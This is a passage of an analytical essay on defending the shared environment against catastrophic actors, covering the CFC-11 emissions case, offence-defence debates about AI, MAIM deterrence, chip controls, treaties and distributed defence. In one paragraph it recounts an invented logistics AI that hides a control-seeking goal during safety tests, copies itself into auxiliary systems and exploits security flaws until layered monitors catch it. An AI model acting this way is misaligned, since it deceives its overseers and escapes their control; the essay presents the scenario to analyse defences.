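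They first had to rule out innocent explanations. Changes in upper-air circulation can slow the destruction of the gas, and their simulations suggested that this might account for as much as half of the apparent increase, but not all of it. The difference in concentration between the northern hemisphere, where most industry is, and the southern had grown by 50%, which happened in the simulations only when emissions rose. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with other industrial gases in air from eastern Asia. Old products could have caused the increase only if they had started leaking about twice as fast as fifteen years earlier, which seemed improbable. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

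*Nature* published this finding in May 2018, about five years after the emissions began to rise. A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) located much of the source. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan are close enough to eastern China to detect its pollution. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how the researchers used weather data to simulate the pollution's path. The simulations pointed to the area in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces, where emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year. That was 40 to 60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

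Air samples could not identify the industry responsible, but investigators had a likely answer. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports by the *New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. According to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, China's environment ministry disputed the scientists' findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties. The authorities had already begun inspections in 2018 and closed some illegal plants.

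Emissions then dropped quickly. NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the two global measuring networks, gives these averages in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| Before the increase (2008–2012) | 56 | 7 |
| During it (from 2014) | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

*A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) established the regional figures. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that the global decline came too early for the pandemic to have caused it, and suggests that stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere probably did.

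The world took about five years to announce the problem, another year to locate much of it, and little more than a year in all to bring emissions down. In a statement from CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, Montzka called the episode a major test that the treaty appears to have passed. That seems fair, because the instruments revealed production missing from official reports without anyone entering a factory, and later showed that it had fallen.

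The success was incomplete. Chinese inspectors found much less CFC-11 production than the air measurements implied. Nobody identified the sources outside eastern China, because the monitoring networks had gaps. The illegal producers also left behind between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11, probably in foam, which will leak for many years. But Montzka and colleagues expect the episode to add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere, provided the production doesn't resume.

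The treaty's members responded by expanding measurements in important regions, according to the University of Bristol (2021), but they may struggle to maintain these measurements. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. The recovery is still on track, according to NOAA (2026), though Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting raw materials from chemical plants could delay it by up to a decade.

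### Why CFC-11 was an easy case

The illegal emissions rose to a new level and stayed there for several years rather than growing exponentially, while natural processes removed about 2% of the gas from the air each year, as Montzka told the Associated Press (2018). The total in the atmosphere kept falling. Five years of undetected cheating therefore threatened to delay the ozone layer's recovery but did not reverse it.

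If illegal production had doubled every year from 13,000 tonnes, it would have reached about 416,000 tonnes a year by the time the discovery was published. Total emissions peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, before the ban took effect. Scientists would surely have spotted such a large increase sooner, but they would have had less than five years between the first 13,000 tonnes and a return to that peak.

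CFC-11 is also a recognisable molecule with no known natural source, and a network of instruments had tracked it for forty years. Nobody runs a comparable network for an organism or machine that does not yet exist. The emissions apparently came from firms that wanted cheap foam, in a country whose government had signed the treaty and could close their factories. A fine would not have stopped an omnicidal actor, and a superpower could have kept inspectors out.

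The precedent is encouraging for other industrial gases. If the networks could notice an extra 13,000 tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride a year, and emissions doubled every year, the defenders would have about 14 years before the total reached the 350 million tonnes that would warm the planet by about 6 degrees. They would find the polluter years before then, and the difficulty would be making it stop.

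### The case for the attacker

Scholars of war have long debated whether attack or defence is easier. For AI, *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the overall balance as unclear and contentious. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* also reaches no firm conclusion, but it includes two arguments that favour attackers.

One obstacle is that defenders must obey the law. An intent-aligned system acts for people or organisations whom courts can punish, while a hostile system can break into computers, steal money and bribe people. The analysis considers five kinds of organisation that might run a defensive AI. A private security company has few legal powers outside its clients' own systems. Police can act only on their own territory and after somebody breaks a law. An army can act abroad, but its target may treat that as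 an act of war, and a secret service runs the same risk if someone discovers its operation. An AI that advised or replaced a head of state would have the widest powers, though voters might not accept it.

Suppose a defector builds reactors and factories in a country that has legalised them. Foreign police would have no authority to shut them down, and the owner may sincerely deny that they are dangerous. Governments could change laws or declare emergencies within six years, so the law would slow the defence against an industry but not necessarily defeat it. To do the same within three and a half hours, they would need to have agreed on the rules beforehand.

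The second argument, the "single domain theorem", is that the defence as a whole fails if attackers win in any one domain where victory is enough for a takeover. The analysis estimates the balance between attack and defence in six domains and describes these estimates as speculative.

| Domain | Who has the advantage now | How AI could help attackers | How AI could help defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
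| Biology | Attackers, strongly | Faster design of new pathogens | Faster detection, vaccines that spread by themselves |
| Computer networks | Attackers, moderately | Finding and exploiting flaws | Proofs that software is secure, automatic repairs |
| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps attackers | Propaganda on a large scale | Checking claims and sources |
| Persuading individuals | Unclear | Arguments tailored to each person | Advisers that recognise manipulation |
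| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | Better drones, new weapons | Surveillance, lasers, stronger infrastructure |
| Places in the economy | Uncertain | Earning or stealing resources | Taking those places first |

The theorem is true almost by definition, so it cannot show that attackers will win anywhere. Most of the rows also concern control of people and computers, which a defector does not need to ruin the air. The first row is worrying because one organism that nobody can recall would be enough to do lasting damage, and defenders could not make up for it by winning in the other five rows.

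### Is the history of war reassuring?

Maxwell Tabarrok argued in his 2023 essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that weapons have improved enormously while the share of people killed in wars shows no long-run trend. One possible reason is that attackers soon have to defend themselves against copies of their own weapons, so they look for defences too.

*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* gives several reasons to find this less comforting. Death rates do not measure the balance directly, since wars that favour defenders can drag on and kill more people, as the First World War did. A temporary advantage for attackers is enough to destroy a society permanently. The worst wars have also become deadlier. Wars that killed more than one person in a thousand worldwide were unknown before 1600 and have happened several times a century since. One reader replied that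 earlier wars were just as destructive for the countries that fought them, but modern wars involve more of the planet at once.

The most relevant reason for a shared environment is that an AI system may not need a defence against its own weapon. In the essay's example, a system makes the atmosphere unbreathable. People would have to spend enormous sums on sealed environments, and most would probably die anyway, while a system that no longer needed human workers would hardly suffer. Tabarrok's feedback would then disappear. A commenter added that in wars between people, at almost any scale, the victor hopes to have somewhere livable afterwards, and suggested that what people have done to rainforests, buffalo and rats might be a better guide than those wars.

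That is a strong reason not to treat centuries of military history as evidence of safety. This reason is weaker for human defectors, since most of them do need a livable world, and conquerors' restraint is no guide to accidents. The essay also rejects the conclusion that the concept of an offence-defence balance is useless here, because people still need to know whether they could, for example, stop an AI from seizing nuclear weapons.

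### The case for the defenders

Optimists argue that if a careful majority owns 99% of the world's factories, laboratories and computers, it can try many defences at once and withstand the failure of some. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* concedes that lawful defenders may also have more money, staff and public credibility, as well as the cooperation of the authorities. These advantages help most when a defence is expensive but feasible, and don't help when no method exists, as with deflecting an asteroid in 1825.

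Careful actors might also get powerful AI first. Let *a* be the time an attacker needs to develop a weapon, *d* the time defenders need to develop a counter to it, and *l* the delay before they start. The defence is ready in time if

*l* + *d* ≤ *a*

Early access can make *l* negative. If defenders begin six months before the attacker, they can finish a counter at the same time as the weapon even if the counter takes six months longer to develop. But they have to guess the weapon correctly, because a head start on countering the wrong one helps little.

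The third advantage is that defences can overlap, as in safety engineers' Swiss cheese model. Each layer has holes, but an attack succeeds only if it gets through every layer. If three independent layers each stop 80% of attacks, only 0.8% (0.2³) get through. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* illustrates this with an invented logistics system that passes its safety tests while hiding a goal of gaining more control. After release, it hides copies of itself in auxiliary computer systems and separately exploits security flaws to gain access to the industrial controls of partner companies' warehouses. Separate monitors notice strange traffic and unusual computer use, and officials with good AI advice isolate the system before it can go further. The story explains how layered defences are meant to work, but it is not evidence that they would work in practice.

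A layer of defense protects only the route it covers. If an attacker can choose among six routes, and five have three good layers each but the sixth has none, the attacker can take the sixth. Even on a route with three layers, the chance that all three fail is the product of their individual failure rates only if they fail independently, which they might not do if copies of one AI model ran all three.

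### What happens as both sides invest more?

An automated economy would give both attackers and defenders far more to spend. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled the effect of greater investment by both sides on ground invasions and on cyberattacks against flawed software. In both models, extra investment favours attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high enough.

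A toy version of the software case shows why. A program has 20 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find any given flaw with probability *p*. Attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and the defenders don't, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*). When both sides search a little and *p* is 10%, attackers have 1.8 usable flaws on average. The average rises to 5 when *p* is 50%, then falls back to 1.8 at 90% and to 0.2 at 99%, because the defenders have found and repaired nearly every flaw.

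This result is a reason to doubt that AI will simply make every attack easier, although it also implies that the defenders' position may worsen before it improves. The benefit comes from saturation, the point at which defenders have no gaps left to close. Saturation seems achievable for factories, since satellites can watch all of the Earth's limited surface, but much harder for bacteria in soil and seawater, where the gaps are practically endless. Both sides also have to reach the high level of investment before the attack, and the model doesn't establish whether they would.

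In 2026 The Course Correct, a series of essays on AI and biotechnology, made a more basic criticism, arguing that there is no single offence-defence balance to shift. The balance is a ratio of costs, and it depends on who is attacking whom and for what. In the essay's example, one country needs $3 to attack its neighbour for every $1 the neighbour spends on defence, a ratio of 3:1. The neighbour needs only $1 to attack for every $6 the first country spends on defence, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1:2, and a result below 1 means that both countries do comparatively better by attacking, even though the first is worse at it.

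The essay then supposes that the first country builds impenetrable walls against invasion. A third country has stockpiled a contagious biological weapon but never used it, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear, so a purely defensive structure has made the worst attack more likely.

The same could happen with a shared environment. A defector who lived in a sealed habitat would have less reason to keep the outside air breathable, even though sealed habitats look like a harmless defence. The essay recommends asking which attacks each defence makes easier, and putting more effort into alliances and into institutions that investigate threats. It doesn't conclude that people should stop building defences. This advice is sensible, and it counts against any general verdict for optimists or pessimists. It is more useful to ask what defenders could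 do about each kind of damage.

### Interception, repair and shelter

Defenders could intercept the process before the damage becomes irreversible, repair the damage to restore what people have lost, or keep people alive in shelters while the outside world stays dangerous.

| Threat | Interception | Repair | Shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating industry | Feasible for years, because the plants stand still and give off heat | The planet cools within a decade or two after the machines stop | Cooled buildings and colder regions |
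| Replicating machines | Only with defences already in place | Filters might clear the air, and life could regrow from protected stocks | Difficult, because walls must keep out machines the size of bacteria |
| Mirror bacteria | Before release, or perhaps at the first site | Only in small areas, with constant treatment | Sealed and filtered habitats, indefinitely |
| Sulphur cooling | Ground the aircraft | The droplets fall within a year or two | Stored food |
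| Greenhouse gases | Shut down the sources | Years of surplus energy for carbon dioxide, and far harder for fluorinated gases | Cooled buildings and colder regions |
| Nuclear winter | Only before the cities burn | The soot clears in about a decade | Food made without sunlight |

Interception looks most promising against industry. Defenders can cut its power lines, block its imports or bomb it, and a plant that loses one scarce part may stop working. They can also wait a while and still be able to intervene. With organisms, defenders depend almost entirely on preventing the release, because interception afterwards is so difficult and the later remedies are so poor.

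Repair depends on how long the cause of the damage lasts and whether it reproduces. Heat and sulphur go away by themselves once the source stops. Carbon dioxide has to be removed, which a rich economy could afford. A reproducing organism can undo a cleanup because the surviving cells multiply again. If defenders kill 99.9% of a population that doubles weekly, it recovers in ten weeks. No cleanup can reverse an extinction, but keeping stocks of seeds, cells and genomes would be a cheap precaution.

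The main difficulty in sheltering everyone is construction. The microbe factories that could feed everyone on about 4 TW of electricity could in principle supply the air too, because turning carbon dioxide and water into food releases about as much oxygen as people use in metabolizing it. But if each of eight billion people had 30 square metres, the sealed floor space would cover 240,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of the United Kingdom. An automated economy might build that much with several years' warning. With a few months' warning it could save only a small part of the population, and with a few hours' warning only those already inside.

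Keeping a sealed habitat running is also difficult. In 1991 eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a glass-covered set of miniature ecosystems in Arizona. Within about sixteen months the oxygen fell from 21% of the air to around 14%, because soil microbes were consuming it faster than the plants replaced it, and the operators had to pump in more. They could do so because the air outside was still good. Simpler habitats that rely on machines would avoid that problem, but they would need spare parts for as long as the danger lasted, which might be forever after a release of mirror bacteria.

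### When the defence does the damage

Any response strong enough to work on a planetary scale could also harm the planet. Bombing a defector that ran on nuclear power, for example, could spread radioactive material across several countries. A defector whose industry doubled every year from 0.2 TW would produce 6.4 TW of heat after five years. If reactors supplied it all, there would be about 2,100 large ones, nearly five times as many as the world has now. Defenders would do better to cut the cables and the fuel supply than to attack the reactors directly. If the defector had nuclear weapons, trying to stop it could end in a nuclear winter.

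Keeping up with the defector would also warm the Earth. If the defenders stayed twelve times as strong, the two sides together would use about 83 TW after five years, enough to cause only a twentieth of a degree of warming. After ten years they would use nearly 2,700 TW and cause about 1.6 degrees of warming, more than nine-tenths of it from the defenders' own machines. Intercepting the defector early would therefore cause much less warming than a long arms race.

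*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* lists self-spreading vaccines as a possible biological defence, but these would be living or virus-like agents released on purpose. They would mutate and cross borders whether or not the neighbours agreed, and they would be hard to recall. Similar doubts apply to a permanent shield of nanomachines and to releasing warming gases to counter someone else's cooling.

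The need to act quickly makes these mistakes more likely. With only hours to respond, governments would have no time to confer and would have to let machines or junior officers act on an alarm. If a real attack came once a century and the alarm went off wrongly once a year, about 99 alarms in 100 would be false. That error rate might be tolerable if the response were to launch a fleet of nets that drifts harmlessly to the ground, but not if it were to fire missiles at another country's reactors.

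## Can prevention succeed where defence would fail?

A defence that starts after the first alarm would probably come too late to stop a released organism or fast-spreading machines, and it might do damage of its own. Other actors could instead try to stop the defector from starting. They can threaten it, deny it the materials it needs, or agree on rules and watch for anyone who breaks them.

### What a threat needs

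Deterrence makes a harmful act cost more than it brings. Suppose a defector expects to gain *B*, others identify and punish it with probability *q*, and the punishment costs it *L*. A defector that weighs gains against losses will hold back if

*qL* > *B*

Deterrence can work even when detection is unreliable. If the act is worth 10 to the culprit and the punishment would take away 100, the threat works as long as the others catch the culprit more than one time in ten.

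Deterrence works badly when nobody can trace the act, because *q* is then close to zero. Investigators can locate a factory, but they might be unable to tell which laboratory made a mirror bacterium found in a river. An omnicidal operator who expects to die anyway has little to lose, so *L* is small however harsh the punishment. People who cause harm by mistake never weigh the punishment against what they would gain, although the prospect of ruinous fines could make them check their work more carefully. The threat must also be believable, and governments facing a dying biosphere might have more urgent things to do than punish those responsible.

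### The nuclear record

No two of the nine nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war. In January 2026 more than 2,000 of their warheads were on missiles ready for rapid launch, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, but both sides took steps to avoid escalation, according to SIPRI findings reported in Russia Herald's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). Nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting, though fear of them may have helped limit it.

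Luck may also explain part of the record. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the think tank Chatham House, describes a series of nuclear close calls that the usual story of successful deterrence leaves out. It counts at least 13 since 1962, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses*.

We can infer little from the nuclear record about a world with many more actors, as a rough calculation shows. The nine nuclear states have held their weapons for about 500 country-years in total. If each had a 0.6% chance per year of starting a nuclear war with another, there would still be about a 5% chance of no such war in that time. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone cannot rule out 0.6%. At that rate, there would be a 45% chance that at least one of a hundred independent actors would start a war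 in a single year.

Herd pointed out that the nuclear standoff has had only nine participants. One reader replied that more participants should strengthen deterrence, because everyone else would naturally ally against an aggressor. That seems right if the aggressor wants to conquer and then govern. It is less reassuring if an actor needs to release something only once, because each new participant makes it more likely that the alliance will fail to deter someone.

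The nuclear states are also unusually easy to deter, because they are governments with cities to lose and other governments can usually see where a missile came from. Their record therefore supports using deterrence against a superpower that is considering cooling the planet too far, but it is little evidence that deterrence would work against a small group with a dangerous organism.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

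*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work), its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. They would begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, then move on to bombing data centres and, if necessary, wider hostilities. Knowing this, states should hesitate to try.

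The name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare the threat to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, which are meant to prevent a weapon rather than avenge its use. They argue that data centres make good targets because they are too large and hot to hide easily underground.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. A rival must be unable to carry out the forbidden act without crossing a red line. Others must be able to communicate and monitor that line, and must have the means and the will to respond. The threatened loss must outweigh the gain, and the rival must care about losses.

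MIRI doubts that MAIM meets several of these conditions. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. But automation increases gradually, so there may be no clear moment to act, and little time may remain once the line is reached. The plan is also circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

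Sabotage might also only delay a project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both countries continued at a slower pace.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a delay is still useful. A state that wanted to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also say that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no one seems to want to test exactly where that threshold lies. They add that most projections have automated research taking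 months or years to reach superintelligence.

The point about ambiguity is persuasive for governments that talk to each other. A harder objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND (quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja), is that a state that defies the threat risks losing the same AI project it would give up by obeying. Unless defiance puts something more at risk, a determined state may as well try. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to threaten other assets, which is more likely to start a war.

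*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and some of them may not have heard of it. It also says the arrangement is likely to be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. But it notes that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation, so these problems are not decisive reasons to reject deterrence.

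By mid-2026 the United States still lacked a clear national strategy for AI deterrence, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) noted. It recommends punishing theft of American AI models and attacks on American data centres, which would discourage the sabotage that MAIM depends on. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that protecting it too well could look like an escalation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers resilience combined with mutual restraint and assurances.

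MAIM would help protect the shared environment mainly by limiting how many actors obtain the most powerful AI. It would not stop someone whose AI was already good enough to design an organism. Its methods might work better against a runaway industry. If the industry doubles every year, destroying 11% of its machines sets it back two months, and destroying 90% sets it back 3.3 years. To stop it growing, saboteurs would have to destroy half its machines every year.

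### Giving many governments an off switch

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence addresses the problem that rivals cannot see each other's projects. Most advanced computing would move to a few sites under an international organisation, which would monitor how members used the computing power and cut off those who broke the rules. Governments would also hold remote off switches that a minority of them, perhaps 30%, could trigger together. As a last resort, a single state could bomb a site, so the sites would be far from cities.

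With twenty members and a 30% threshold, six governments could shut down a project that the other fourteen wanted to protect. This guards against a captured organisation or a conspiracy of large states. But a low threshold creates a risk if defences also run on those computers, because a defector that bribed six governments, or stole their keys, could switch off the AI coordinating the response to its attack.

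Setting up such a system would also be dangerous. The proposal would have France, Britain and other European states pressure the leading AI powers by announcing in advance when they might intervene, with missile strikes as the last step. Its author is unsure whether this would do more good than harm. An actor that secretly kept enough chips, or needed only an ordinary laboratory, would be outside the system from the start.

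### Denying the means

Someone who does not fear punishment may still be unable to get the necessary equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine deterrence between states with limits on what rogue actors can obtain. They compare AI chips to fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and the differences between the two are also informative.

| What a defector needs | What makes control possible | What weakens control |
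|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Large plants make it, and inspectors can weigh and count it | A state can expel the inspectors |
| Advanced AI chips | Very few factories can make them | Better algorithms need fewer chips |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) | A developer can guard the file before releasing it | Copies cost almost nothing, and nobody can recall a published file |
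| Robots | China makes most of the strong magnets in their motors | Many firms make robots, and robots can help make more |
| Biological supplies | Companies can check orders for DNA | Small laboratories can increasingly make their own |

International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a first bomb. Unlike those amounts, the number of chips needed for a given AI capability might fall about tenfold a year. This would happen if, each year, better training methods tripled what a chip can achieve and later refinements tripled it again. A dangerous project that needed 100,000 chips today would then need about 1,000 in two years and 100 in three. Inspectors who could reliably find only sites with more than 1,000 chips could no longer count on finding the project after two years.

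Chip manufacture is still the strongest choke point on AI in late 2026, because a new actor cannot quickly build an advanced chip factory. MIRI would draw its red line at chip manufacture, or at the gathering of many chips in data centres, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. China's growing chip industry will give buyers another source, so such controls would increasingly need Chinese cooperation. They also do nothing about chips already sold, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

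Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, thought the idea of a "facility" would be irrelevant to AI research. He was wrong about the leading models of the 2020s, which rely on enormous data centres, but he could still turn out to be right if costs keep falling. Controlling facilities already doesn't work for models with open weights. A government or developer can keep a dangerous model from being published, but no inspector can find every copy afterwards.

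Biological work can also happen in small spaces. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly ran a weapons programme with about 40,000 staff, and Western intelligence agencies learned its true size only from defectors. A programme with forty staff would be even harder to find. Hughes describes George Church's proposal to register every DNA synthesiser with an international authority, fit it with an electronic locator, program it not to make dangerous sequences, and sell it only to approved laboratories. These controls would obstruct an amateur more than a government that could build its own synthesisers.

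Restricting materials would work better against mirror life for now. Nobody can extract the mirror-image components of DNA from ordinary organisms, and few chemists can make them, so limits on their sale would be hard to get around. Freitas's proposed moratorium on free-roaming replicators could not be enforced this way, because his designs consist mostly of carbon.

Controls on fissile material, which governments created to limit bombs, could also help against overheating, since a defector would need fusion or breeder reactors to produce enough heat. Most breeder designs turn uranium into plutonium, which inspectors already track, and thousands of such reactors would be very hard to hide. But inspectors could only report them. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its weapons anyway.

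### What environmental treaties require

Three existing agreements show how governments have tried to protect a shared environment by consent.

The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) dates from the 1970s. In the text published by the United Nations, members promise not to use environmental modification as a weapon against any other member if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe, and not to help anyone else do so. The convention does not restrict peaceful uses, as noted in the legal database ECOLEX's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*.

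That exception leaves out most of the defectors considered here. A state that cools the planet to save its own harvests has no hostile purpose, and neither does a firm whose reactors overheat the planet. A member that suffers an attack can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. A state that hasn't joined the convention has no duties under it and isn't protected by the members' promise.

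The Montreal Protocol handles outsiders better. Its members must phase out ozone-destroying chemicals and must not trade in them with non-members. Richer countries help pay for poorer ones to switch. Suppose staying out saves a country 10 units a year but loses it 1 unit a year in trade for each country that has joined. It will stay out while there are fewer than ten members and join once there are more. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, but membership does not guarantee compliance, as the illegal production of CFC-11 in China showed.

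Trade penalties work on countries that need to trade. A fully automated economy that made everything it used could ignore them, and so could an actor that expected to win or die within a few years. It also helped the Protocol that chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned gases. But actors trying to double their industry every year may have no equally profitable substitute for growth.

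The London Protocol, which regulates dumping at sea, covers ocean fertilisation, which means adding iron or other nutrients to seawater so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. According to *Marine geoengineering*, from the UN's shipping agency (the IMO), members agreed in 2008 to allow it only for legitimate scientific research, and in 2010 adopted a procedure for judging which projects qualify. Neither resolution was legally binding. In 2012 a company nevertheless released about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate off western Canada, hoping to increase salmon stocks and sell carbon credits.

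A 2013 amendment would make the rules binding once two-thirds of the members accept it, which meant 29 of the 43 members at the time, based on figures in PortNews (2013). It is still not in force, because only nine states had ratified it by 2026, according to OSPAR (2026), the body that oversees the north-east Atlantic's environmental treaty. Even in force, it would bind only the states that accepted it. A company could avoid it by loading its iron in a country outside the treaty and using a ship registered there.

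These agreements are most useful for governments that would rather cooperate but fear that others will cheat. They also create laboratories, reporting rules and working relationships that a coalition could use in an emergency. But a treaty that takes more than thirteen years to enter into force is a poor response to an industry that could grow eight-thousandfold in that time.

### A coalition that watches

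Herd suggests a faster arrangement in which the first AGI holders form a loose coalition and use their systems to watch the whole world for dangerous projects. AI could compare satellite images, electricity use and equipment orders on a scale that human inspectors could not manage. Hughes had earlier called for global surveillance backed by penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He thought a complete ban on dangerous technologies would fail because people want their benefits, and that it would also block research on defences.

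How much privacy people would lose depends on the threat. Satellites can detect a steelworks or a hot reactor without anyone's messages being read. To find a small mirror-life laboratory, the coalition would need to see orders, laboratory records and perhaps what scientists ask their AI systems. Herd mentions AI researcher Steve Omohundro's idea that encryption might allow universal monitoring without a universal loss of privacy, but does not know whether it is possible. Hughes argues that regulators can spot threats more easily in open societies, where trade unions and civic groups help monitor research and raise the alarm. This would help more against a polluting factory than against a few people working quietly in a basement.

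A coalition must also decide what to do about a suspicious site. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a strike could start a nuclear war if the target belonged to a nuclear power, and would be even worse if the site turned out to be harmless.

Voting could reduce such mistakes. Suppose each of three members would approve a strike on 90% of dangerous sites and 10% of harmless ones.

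| Rule | Dangerous sites struck | Harmless sites struck |
|---|---|---|
| One member decides | 90% | 10% |
| Two of three must agree | 97% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 73% | 0.1% |

A majority vote among three members leads to fewer mistaken strikes and fewer missed dangerous sites than one member deciding alone. Requiring unanimity avoids nearly all mistaken strikes but misses over a quarter of the dangerous sites. These figures assume that the members judge independently, so voting would help little if all three relied on copies of the same AI.

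The coalition could also become the defector. It could use a system able to find and destroy any project on Earth to protect its own dangerous projects, or it could lose control of that system. *Against racing to AGI* warns that states policing their rivals would need AI that strongly favours their own side, which might encourage those systems to seek power, though it adds that states would probably train their AI that way anyway.

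Whether a coalition is worth this risk depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. If twenty actors each have a 1% yearly chance of a destructive act, a coalition that stops 95% of attempts cuts the yearly risk from those actors from 18% to 1%. The coalition then makes the world safer unless its own yearly chance of causing a disaster is above roughly 17%. But if each actor's chance is 0.01%, the risk without a coalition is only 0.2%, and a coalition with even a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster would make things worse. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, which is a strong reason to begin with powers that are easy to withdraw, such as satellite monitoring, and to keep the power to strike separate.

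### Spreading defences instead

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, prefers a different approach because he fears concentrated power. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argued for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over others, and spreading them widely. His examples include better air filtering, rapid vaccines and more secure software.

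The case for distributed defence is strong where protection works locally. Clean indoor air makes a town safer from an airborne disease even if its government is incompetent and its neighbours do nothing. Nobody needs to identify the attacker or agree on whom to attack in response. If thousands of towns have their own defences, no single traitor or faulty order can remove them all, and a tyrant gains no new weapon. Nobody has to guess which government will remain trustworthy for a century, either.

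Hendrycks and colleagues warn that widespread access to capable AI virologists and hackers would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. This does not refute Buterin's proposal to spread defences selectively, but defensive capabilities are hard to separate from offensive ones when the same AI can design a vaccine and a pathogen.

Distributing defences widely does less to protect the open environment. Air filters and sealed homes would protect people indoors, but not forests. Vaccines for people would not protect wild plants from mirror bacteria, and no household device can remove waste heat or sulphur hexafluoride from the planet.

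Some widely distributed technologies would still protect everyone. Thousands of independent air and water monitors could detect a new particle or organism sooner, and no government could easily hide the results. Seed banks and food factories in many countries would help people and species recover. These measures give people more time to respond or make more of the damage repairable, but somebody must still stop the source.

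Buterin accepts that defensive technology may not be enough. In 2025 he suggested, as a fallback, AI chips that would stop working unless several international bodies renewed their permission every week. In an emergency, the world could then cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Such a pause could delay a defector that still needed large data centres to design its machines, but it would not stop a factory that could run on ordinary computers or an organism already in the soil.
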